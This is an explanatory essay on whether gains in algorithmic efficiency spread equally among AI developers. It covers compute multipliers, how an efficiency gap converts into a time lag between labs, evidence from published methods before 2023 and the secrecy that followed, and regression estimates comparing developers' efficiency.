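# Are algorithmic efficiency gains shared equally among AI developers, and what do unequal gains mean for the race to build stronger models?

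## What is algorithmic efficiency, and what would it mean for developers to share it equally?

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability an AI developer gets from a given amount of computation. Computation is among the largest costs of building a modern AI model, and the amount needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that if efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. The trend predates chatbots, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the computation required for image classification halved every nine months.

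The companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do not all use the same methods. If good methods reach everyone quickly, the company with the most chips should build the strongest model. Otherwise, a company can lead with fewer chips, and its rivals may be unable to catch up by buying more.

### Compute, loss and the multiplier

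Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) collects estimates for OpenAI's models, which range from about 4×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019 to between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023.

Developers spend this compute in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it useful and able to reason, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well.

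Pretraining loss is a convenient measure of how well a model predicts text. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, measured on text the model has never seen. If that probability is typically one in ten, the loss is about 2.3, and if it rises to one in eight, the loss falls to about 2.1, so lower is better. The same quantity is also reported as log-perplexity. A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

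Loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Two developers could therefore be equally efficient at pretraining but differ widely in the capability they finally get for their compute.

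To compare methods, researchers ask how much compute each one needs to reach the same place. The factor by which an improvement cuts that requirement is its compute multiplier. A new method that reaches the old result with a tenth of the compute has a multiplier of 10. Effective compute is then

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute.

A multiplier is always relative to some baseline method, so it makes much more sense to say that one developer's multiplier is four times another's than to say that a developer "has a multiplier of 4" without naming the baseline.

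Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI explains the idea with a diagram. The horizontal axis is training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right means ten times more compute. The vertical axis is capability. A developer who keeps the same methods and uses more compute moves up a straight line. Better methods give a second line, parallel to the first and to its left. The horizontal distance between the lines shows the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute the better methods need to reach the same capability. The vertical distance shows how much more capability they give for the same amount of compute. If capability rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a multiplier of 4 is worth about 6 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6.

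This picture is oversimplified in a few ways. The word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading, since Ho thinks a large share of the measured gains comes from better data. The usual definition does include data; Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for example, covers data, algorithms and training techniques. The lines may not be parallel, in which case the multiplier depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines an architecture worth 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, moves a developer's line to the left but doesn't let anyone reach a capability that nobody had before. A count of operations also misses some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts into this group everything that fits a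 training program to particular chips, which lowers the cost of training without changing the FLOP total.

### Four questions in one

People who ask whether developers share algorithmic progress may be asking how efficient each developer is, how fast each one improves, how much they copy from one another, or what advances the frontier. Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on another.

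Equal levels of efficiency would mean that two developers get the same capability from the same compute on the same date. Researchers have often assumed this in statistical work because it is hard to estimate anything otherwise. Ho made this assumption in an earlier paper, in which efficiency depended only on the calendar, and now calls it "clearly false". By Ho's account, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the estimated pace of progress in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's figure. For example, if the later models in a dataset come mostly from the more efficient developers, differences between companies will show up in the regression as progress over time.

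A developer that is behind can still improve as fast as the leader, so rates of improvement need to be compared separately. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic was moving faster, so which company appeared to be improving faster depended on when they were compared. Capability depends on spending as well as efficiency, so these rates alone cannot show that either company's efficiency grew faster.

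Another question is whether followers can reuse what leaders found. The usual evidence is catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that got there with less training compute than any before them. From 2023 to 2025, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the lines. An earlier estimate, for pretraining alone between 2012 and 2023, was a factor of about 3 a year.

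Such numbers are not proof that methods spread, because the record-setting models can come from any developer, including the leader. A single secretive laboratory could produce the whole trend by shrinking its own models, even if no other developer improved. A follower can also reach an old capability with little compute by rediscovering a method or by distillation, without learning what the leader did.

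The frontier may advance through better methods or through more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found clear efficiency differences between developers but attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. A less efficient developer can lead if it uses enough compute. One that spends 10²⁷ FLOP with ordinary methods has two and a half times the effective compute of a rival that spends 10²⁶ FLOP with methods four times better. Even perfect sharing would therefore not make developers equal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes, in discussing companies with few chips, that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if a new method helps both sides equally.

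Whether efficiency gains are shared equally depends on what "shared equally" means, as two imaginary industries show. In the first, every laboratory publishes everything it finds, but a year late. The others can reuse all of it and every laboratory improves at the same rate, but the one that makes the discoveries is always more efficient than the rest. In the second, nobody publishes anything, but researchers everywhere reach the same ideas at about the same time. The laboratories are equally efficient, although no knowledge has passed between them.

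### Turning a ratio into a lag

Suppose two labs each use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. This is a realistic figure, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, according to company statements discussed by backslashN and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If one lab's compute multiplier is four times the other's, its effective compute, measured against the other's methods, is 4×10²⁶ FLOP. The other lab could match it by using four times as much compute, or by keeping its compute fixed and waiting until its own methods are four times as efficient.

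How long is the wait? If the follower's efficiency improves threefold a year, after *t* years it has improved by a factor of 3ᵗ. Setting 3ᵗ equal to 4 gives

*t* = log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years,

or about fifteen months. In general the lag is the logarithm of the efficiency ratio divided by the logarithm of the follower's yearly improvement.

The answer depends heavily on the overall pace of efficiency gains, which nobody knows well. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. The table gives the lag in years across that range.

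| Follower's efficiency gain per year | Lag if the leader is 4× as efficient | Lag at 10× | Lag at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50× | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

When algorithms improve faster, the same efficiency ratio between two developers corresponds to a shorter lag in time. A leader's advantage could therefore grow in compute while shrinking in months. People who agree on the facts can then disagree about whether the leader is pulling away because they measure the lead in different units.

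If both laboratories improve threefold a year, the ratio stays at 4 and the lag stays at fifteen months. If the leader improves fourfold a year and the follower threefold, the ratio grows by a third each year. After three years, it is about 9.5 and the lag is a little over two years. If the two rates are reversed from the start, the follower catches up in just under five years.

The formula can also convert a delay into an efficiency gap. If a follower gets every method after a fixed delay, its disadvantage is the yearly improvement factor raised to the power of the delay in years. With a one-year delay, the disadvantage is threefold when the field improves threefold a year, and tenfold when it improves tenfold. A lasting difference in efficiency between developers, popularly known as "secret sauce", is therefore possible even if every secret leaks, as long as new secrets replace the old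 ones.

The example holds compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, but real developers keep buying chips. If both laboratories also triple their training compute every year, roughly the historical pace at the frontier, the follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches the leader's old level in about eight months. Comparing release dates and test scores could therefore show a capability lag of eight months when the efficiency lag is fifteen.

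### The claim that sharing has ended

Many economic models of AI assume shared progress, meaning that efficiency gains become available to all developers at about the same time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption but calls it a simplification, because a frontier company may be able to keep its innovations to itself. The assumption matters because, in the paper's analysis, field-wide progress is what allows low-budget models to catch up. If less of the progress were shared, they would catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up in the long run as long as some sharing continued.

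Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the opposing view early and clearly in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that laboratories had published everything until a couple of years earlier, so open models were fairly good and many companies had decent models, whose quality depended mostly on how much money the company had raised. But the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, and they now made nearly all frontier progress. He expected "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models, with a few American companies holding an advantage worth 10×, 100× or more in compute. At the pace he assumed, about half an order of magnitude a year, a 10× to 100× advantage equals two to four years of progress.

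Aschenbrenner was both describing the past and forecasting the future. He forecast an advantage only if the secrets stayed secret, a condition that people who repeat the forecast tend to omit. He thought security at the laboratories was dreadful and that their secrets would probably leak to China unless it changed drastically. He also expected results to vary more among the leading laboratories, since one that seemed to be at the frontier could get stuck while another found the next breakthrough.

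Andy Konwinski offered a more recent version of this view in July 2026, when his Laude Institute convened a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco. Sources' *The AI frontier is closing* reported that he told them the research frontier was closing and control of AI was being "pulled back behind closed doors". His complaint is about access and the concentration of power. It includes no estimate of any developer's efficiency, but it supports the part of the view about secrecy.

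The strongest version of the claim is that until about 2023, developers published their good methods, so at any given time they all had nearly the same efficiency multiplier and differed mainly in how much compute they could afford. On this view, a few laboratories have since kept their best methods secret. They are now more efficient than other developers and are improving faster, and the others can't copy them quickly enough to stop falling further behind.

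This claim requires the efficiency ratio between leaders and followers to have been small before about 2023 and to have grown since. Evidence of secrecy alone would not establish it, nor would evidence that one company is more efficient than another at a single point in time, because both are compatible with followers trailing by a constant delay. The claim can hold even if scale matters more than methods. A laboratory can have both a fourfold advantage in efficiency and a tenfold advantage in chips, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the two are connected, because some improvements mainly benefit developers who already have a lot of compute.

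## Were efficiency gains broadly shared before laboratories stopped publishing?

Most of the large efficiency gains before 2023 were published in research papers, which competitors could use for free. The biggest was the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and about a year later OpenAI built its first GPT model on it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of 103 Transformers and 127 models of other designs to estimate that a Transformer typically reached the same loss with 7.2 times less compute, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, equates this to almost two years of progress by the whole field.

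Scaling laws, which came next, are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Developers can use them to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. OpenAI researchers published an influential set in 2020, but it overstated how much compute should go to model size. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, published a correction in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

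*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The mistake is also some evidence that developers were working from the same knowledge. DeepMind's own Gopher, a large language model from before the correction, followed the 2020 scaling laws too. If each laboratory had relied mainly on private research, it would be a little surprising for leading competitors to make the same error.

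Smaller improvements sometimes take years to spread after they are published because they aren't worth using yet. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer uses. Its inventor published it in 2019, but researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious constraint. It became useful as models grew, and Google's PaLM used it in 2022, followed by the open models Falcon and StarCoder in 2023.

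### How long it took to match GPT-3

The case studies in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* cover whole models instead of single methods. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

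Rethink Priorities attributes the delay mainly to the cost of compute and then to a shortage of engineers who could train models of this size. Algorithmic insights did not significantly slow developers, because most of them became public. The estimated compute cost of the final training run also fell, from $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because of newer chips. Published insights and open-source software had also made the technical challenge easier.

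DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to the same case studies, they lacked the knowledge that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling up were so predictable. OpenAI gave them much of that knowledge by publishing its results. Rethink Priorities guesses that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discoveries, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

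Even in this period, laboratories sometimes delayed publication. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer who got every new method nine months late would be about 2.3 times less efficient than one who had them from the start.

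### Why the eight-month figure cannot settle the question

Ho and colleagues also produced the best-known measurement of progress in these years. They collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and kept the 231 for which they had the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and the loss on one of three standard text collections. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute.

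The starting point is the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and the constants A, B, α and β determine how quickly.

To bring in better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

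effective parameters = N × exp(g × (Y − Y₀))

effective data = D × exp(h × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A billion-parameter model from 2020 then counts as a larger model from 2015. How much larger depends on the rates g and h, which come from fitting the formula to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of g + h. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

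Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 (usually rounded to eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14). At that rate, efficiency improves a little under threefold a year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, though the researchers warn that they don't directly observe a gain of even 10,000× in their data. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period.

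Later versions of the estimate are less certain. In their 2024 NeurIPS paper, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of eight months but gave a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. After a data update, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the same central estimate with an interval of 1.5× to 64× per year. There is also a dispute about what the estimate measures, since the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that growth in compute drove much of the measured progress.

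The two formulas for effective parameters and data treat all developers as equally efficient, because efficiency in them depends only on Y. Suppose that half of all laboratories are four times as efficient as the rest, and that everyone improves threefold a year. As long as the mix of laboratories in the data stays the same and the more efficient ones don't use systematically more or less compute, the method will give an estimate of threefold a year, just as it would if all laboratories were equally efficient. The differences between laboratories end up in the error term, along with measurement noise.

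In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) attributes the bias in the estimated rate to laboratories choosing how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' gains to data, and the estimated rate is too low. The estimate is too high if better methods let laboratories use less data. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden efficiency produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent. Whitfill cautions against taking the sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ to begin with.

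The suggestion that the true rate could be nine times slower comes from one comparison in the same note. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the rate of progress, the larger value implies slower progress. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill describes the ninefold correction as a first pass. The discrepancy is a reason to distrust the precise rate, but it doesn't show which laboratories were ahead.

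The dataset also overrepresents developers who published, because it includes only models with a known parameter count and training data size. It ends in 2023, just as some of the most important developers stopped reporting these numbers.

More recent estimates of the rate are mostly higher, though not reliably so. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

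C = k × log F + b

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. With a slope of 0.168, the average from three generations of Meta's Llama models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to the slope. Llama 2 alone gives 4×, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the range across model families is 1× to 50×. Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate of 3× by Whitfill and two co-authors, with an interval of 2× to 40×. None of these figures fully captures gains in post-training.

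Unlike the 2024 design, the newer one gives every model its own value of b, so it could in principle show that one developer was more efficient than another on the same date. That comparison would still have to assume that the slope from Llama applies to every developer. The researchers use the design to estimate a rate of progress for the field.

### Gopher against the open models

A more direct test compares developers at the same level of compute. In early 2026, a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* made such a comparison by plotting three families of models, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. They were DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, and two open families from 2023, EleutherAI's Pythia and the chip company Cerebras's Cerebras-GPT. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Gopher reached the same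 scores as the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper to explain this.

The post's author asked where the plotted data came from and why a model from 2021 should beat models from 2023. The commenter thought the two open groups had made no simple mistake and were just behind the DeepMind of 2021. The author thought better training data was at least as likely an explanation. Gopher's dataset, MassiveText, contains 2.7 terabytes of news and 2.1 terabytes of books, presumably because Google had scanned so many books. The Pile, the public dataset behind both open model families, contains about 0.1 terabytes of books. The author acknowledged that DeepMind might instead have had unpublished methods or better-tuned settings.

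Differences in data seem more likely than differences in methods to explain most of the gap. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a tenfold difference equals about 27 months of progress. The open models also came out two years later, so they would have been more than four years behind DeepMind if the whole gap came from methods. That is hard to believe, because Cerebras-GPT used the Chinchilla correction and Gopher did not. DeepMind's large advantage in books could plausibly help with a test about how passages continue, though it might help less elsewhere.

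Even so, the usual definition of algorithmic efficiency includes better data, so this explanation doesn't remove the gap. It means that publishing a paper was not enough to share the gain, because DeepMind could describe MassiveText in detail and other developers would still not have the books in it.

The first half of the claim is therefore only partly right. Before 2023 the major methods did spread through publication, usually within a year or two when they were immediately useful, and followers struggled more with compute and engineering than with missing ideas. But shared methods didn't necessarily give developers nearly equal efficiency, and the Gopher comparison is evidence that they didn't. The strength of that evidence is unclear because it comes from one benchmark in a comment thread and compares a leading laboratory with two open projects. It doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google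 and DeepMind were close to one another in 2021.

### How the leading laboratories closed

Developers restricted access to models before they restricted information about methods. Rethink Priorities identified nine models similar to GPT-3 that predated OPT-175B, and none had widely available weights (the trained parameters). In late 2022, it estimated a 70 percent chance that the three top language model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their results than they had in the previous three years.

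In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model and that its post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company withheld the model's size and other details of the architecture, the hardware, the training compute, how it built the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency, but the public has none of the numbers that Ho and colleagues would have needed to include GPT-4 in their dataset.

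DeepMind's new limits on publishing matter because so many ideas used to come from there. In 2022 the laboratory produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, and only Google and Meta had more research impact. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory, by then merged into Google DeepMind, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which draws on that article, researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules mainly targeted papers that could give away methods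 with commercial value or point out flaws in products. DeepMind responded that it still intended to publish its research.

The six-month embargo by itself is a modest restriction, shorter than the estimated delay to the Gopher paper. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the embargo would leave DeepMind 1.7 times as efficient as its readers (3.2 times if it improves tenfold). Papers that are never published could matter much more, but there is no public count of them, and the anonymous remark about the Transformer is only one researcher's impression.

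### The developers who kept publishing

Other companies continued to describe their methods in detail. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its V3 model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists three notable techniques from it. The first shrinks the memory that the model needs to keep track of earlier text. The second improves the "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only a small part of the network. The third trains the model to predict several pieces ahead. DeepSeek also reported how much chip time it used. Josephson gives 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

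Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the recipe for its model Kimi K2, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). The commenter who raised the Gopher comparison listed fifteen techniques from the published work on Kimi K2 and on DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and estimated that the optimizer underlying Moonshot's version gave an efficiency gain of about 2× on its own. Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes technical reports on its models. Publication has continued outside China too. In January 2026, the Korean company SK Telecom released its *A.X K1 Technical Report*, which cites the Chinchilla paper and Google's report on its open Gemma 3 models.

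Several leading developers stopped publishing in 2023, but many of those behind them continued. OpenAI can read how Moonshot trained Kimi K2, for example, but hasn't published how it trained GPT-4. Open papers help followers learn from each other, but they don't by themselves narrow the gap to a leader that can combine the same papers with its own unpublished methods.

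## How large are the differences between developers when someone measures them?

Comparing two developers' efficiency requires models from about the same date, scores on the same test, and a figure for the compute behind each model. Mertens and colleagues collected all three for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate a separate efficiency level for each of ten major developers, which the earlier model by Ho and colleagues did not do, and found large differences. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) are much less reliable than the rest because the data contain very few of their models and outsiders had to guess how much compute those took.

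### From test scores to compute multipliers

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers correct each score for random guessing and convert the result, y, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(y / (1 − y))

A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes about 1, and 88 percent about 2. Scores flatten out as they approach 100 percent, whereas log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fit

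log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect measures how much better models became over time, whoever built them. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models score than small developers' models built with the same compute in the same period. The residual is the part of an individual model's score that compute, period and developer don't explain.

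Tenfold more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so an advantage of 0.789 from any other source is worth a tenfold increase in compute. In general, the compute multiplier is

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

For example, the period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, relative to October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so the later models needed 7.5 times less compute for the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so efficiency rose roughly 3.5× a year, close to the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues call this shared progress, but the regression would give the same figure if every developer had found the same improvements independently.

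The same formula converts the developer effects into multipliers. The last column of the table shows each standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) converted the same way.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Multiplier against small developers | One standard error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 1.3 |
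| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The ranking puts Microsoft and Nvidia at the top and DeepSeek, which is famous for its efficiency, at the bottom. This is strange if "secret sauce" means the methods behind the strongest models. One possible explanation is that small models are easier to make efficient, since a developer can afford to train them many times. The researchers find some support for this, but the relationship between a developer's typical model size and its efficiency isn't statistically significant.

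### OpenAI against DeepSeek

The difference between the OpenAI and DeepSeek effects is 0.523. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.663, so OpenAI is an estimated 10^0.663, or about 4.6, times as efficient as DeepSeek. But one standard error on OpenAI's coefficient corresponds to a factor of 7.5, which is larger than that gap. Within one standard error, OpenAI could be anywhere from 1.4 to 79 times as efficient as the small developers.

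OpenAI's estimate is this uncertain partly because it rests on so little data. Mertens and colleagues gave a company its own effect if they had more than three of its models and at least one scored above 30 percent. They made exceptions for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which suggests that they had no more than three models from each. These models are also far larger than those of the small developers, which magnifies the effect of any error in the slope of 0.789. The same error affects DeepSeek's estimate, so the uncertainty in the 4.6 may be somewhat smaller than a factor of 7.5. Calculating it would require the covariance between the two coefficients, which the published table omits.

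A cruder check is to see whether the comparison survives a change of sample. The researchers also ran the regression on the 122 models from major developers, and on the half of those with the most compute. Applying the conversion formula to each regression, with its own slope, gives these ratios:

| Efficiency ratio | All 809 models | Major developers | Major developers, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
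| OpenAI to DeepSeek | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI to Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI to Google | 1.7 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft to DeepSeek | 27 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft to OpenAI | 5.8 | 9.3 | 0.3 |

OpenAI stays ahead of DeepSeek in all three samples, by a factor of two to five. Among larger models, Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek almost disappears, and OpenAI moves ahead of Microsoft. Whatever made Microsoft's smaller models so efficient evidently did not carry over to its larger ones, at least in these data.

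In the regression on larger models, Nvidia appears to be the baseline, and every other developer comes out more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, even though Nvidia tops the full ranking. No real difference in methods could be that large. The regression covers only 61 models from ten developers, so one or two unusual models can produce such a result.

### How much developers matter overall

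Mertens and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The answer depends on the order in which they add the factors to a regression, so they use a Shapley decomposition, which averages over every order. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation, developers about 18 percent and time about 3 percent. The other 47 percent is specific to individual models. Among the major developers alone, compute explains 45 percent and developers 14 percent.

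These shares depend heavily on which models are in the collection. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every developer had used about the same amount of compute, compute would explain very little and differences between developers would explain much more, even if no developer's methods changed. So the 18 percent is good evidence that developers differ, but it doesn't show how much those differences matter between two rivals that use similar amounts of compute.

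Unexplained variation in efficiency is large even within a single company. Among models from the major developers, after removing the effects of compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That difference corresponds to about 1.3 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 78 percent. Suggested causes are experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

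Some of this spread comes from how the researchers counted compute. Their main source was a public leaderboard for open models on the website Hugging Face, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. When they didn't know how much data a variant was trained on, they used the amount for its base model. A chat model and a coding model built on the same base can therefore be assigned the same compute but have very different scores, even though the developer's underlying methods are the same.

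The spread also limits what anyone can learn from three models. If the residuals roughly follow a bell curve, a 41-fold range implies that the average of three models is typically off by a factor of about 2.3, even if the compute figures are exact. OpenAI's estimated 1.2× lead over Anthropic is well within that error.

### What the 80 to 90 percent refers to

The study is best known for finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Its abstract calls this a share of performance "differences", while *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, MIT FutureTech, calls it a share of performance, which is closer to the calculation. Mertens and colleagues take the best-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each model's predicted log-odds into parts. Compute contributes 77 percent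 for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Starting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, reproduces both published figures. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 percent. Neither calculation compares leading laboratories with each other, so efficiency could still differ greatly between, for example, OpenAI and Google.

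Llama 2 scored 30.2 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 log-odds that doesn't depend on a starting point. In the regression, compute contributes +2.9 to this rise, shared progress +0.7, the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3, and the individual models −1.3. Compute alone therefore accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

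This may overstate the role of compute for two reasons. First, Llama 2 was behind the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times the study's figure for Llama 2, so compute at the frontier grew by much less than the study's factor of 5,000. Second, the regression uses one slope for models of all sizes. Separate fits for the major developers' smaller and larger models gave slopes of 1.096 and 0.467, respectively. With the larger models' slope, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about two thirds.

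Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time and found no significant change. They also tried differently shaped curves in place of the standard log-odds and got very similar results. But neither test allows the slope to differ freely between small and large models, which is what matters here.

### The compute figures for closed models

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. The researchers put it at 10^27.6, or 4×10²⁷ FLOP, using estimates from AI analyst Alan D. Thompson's *Models Table*. They calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. The table lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters, so the compute figure implies about 120 trillion tokens.

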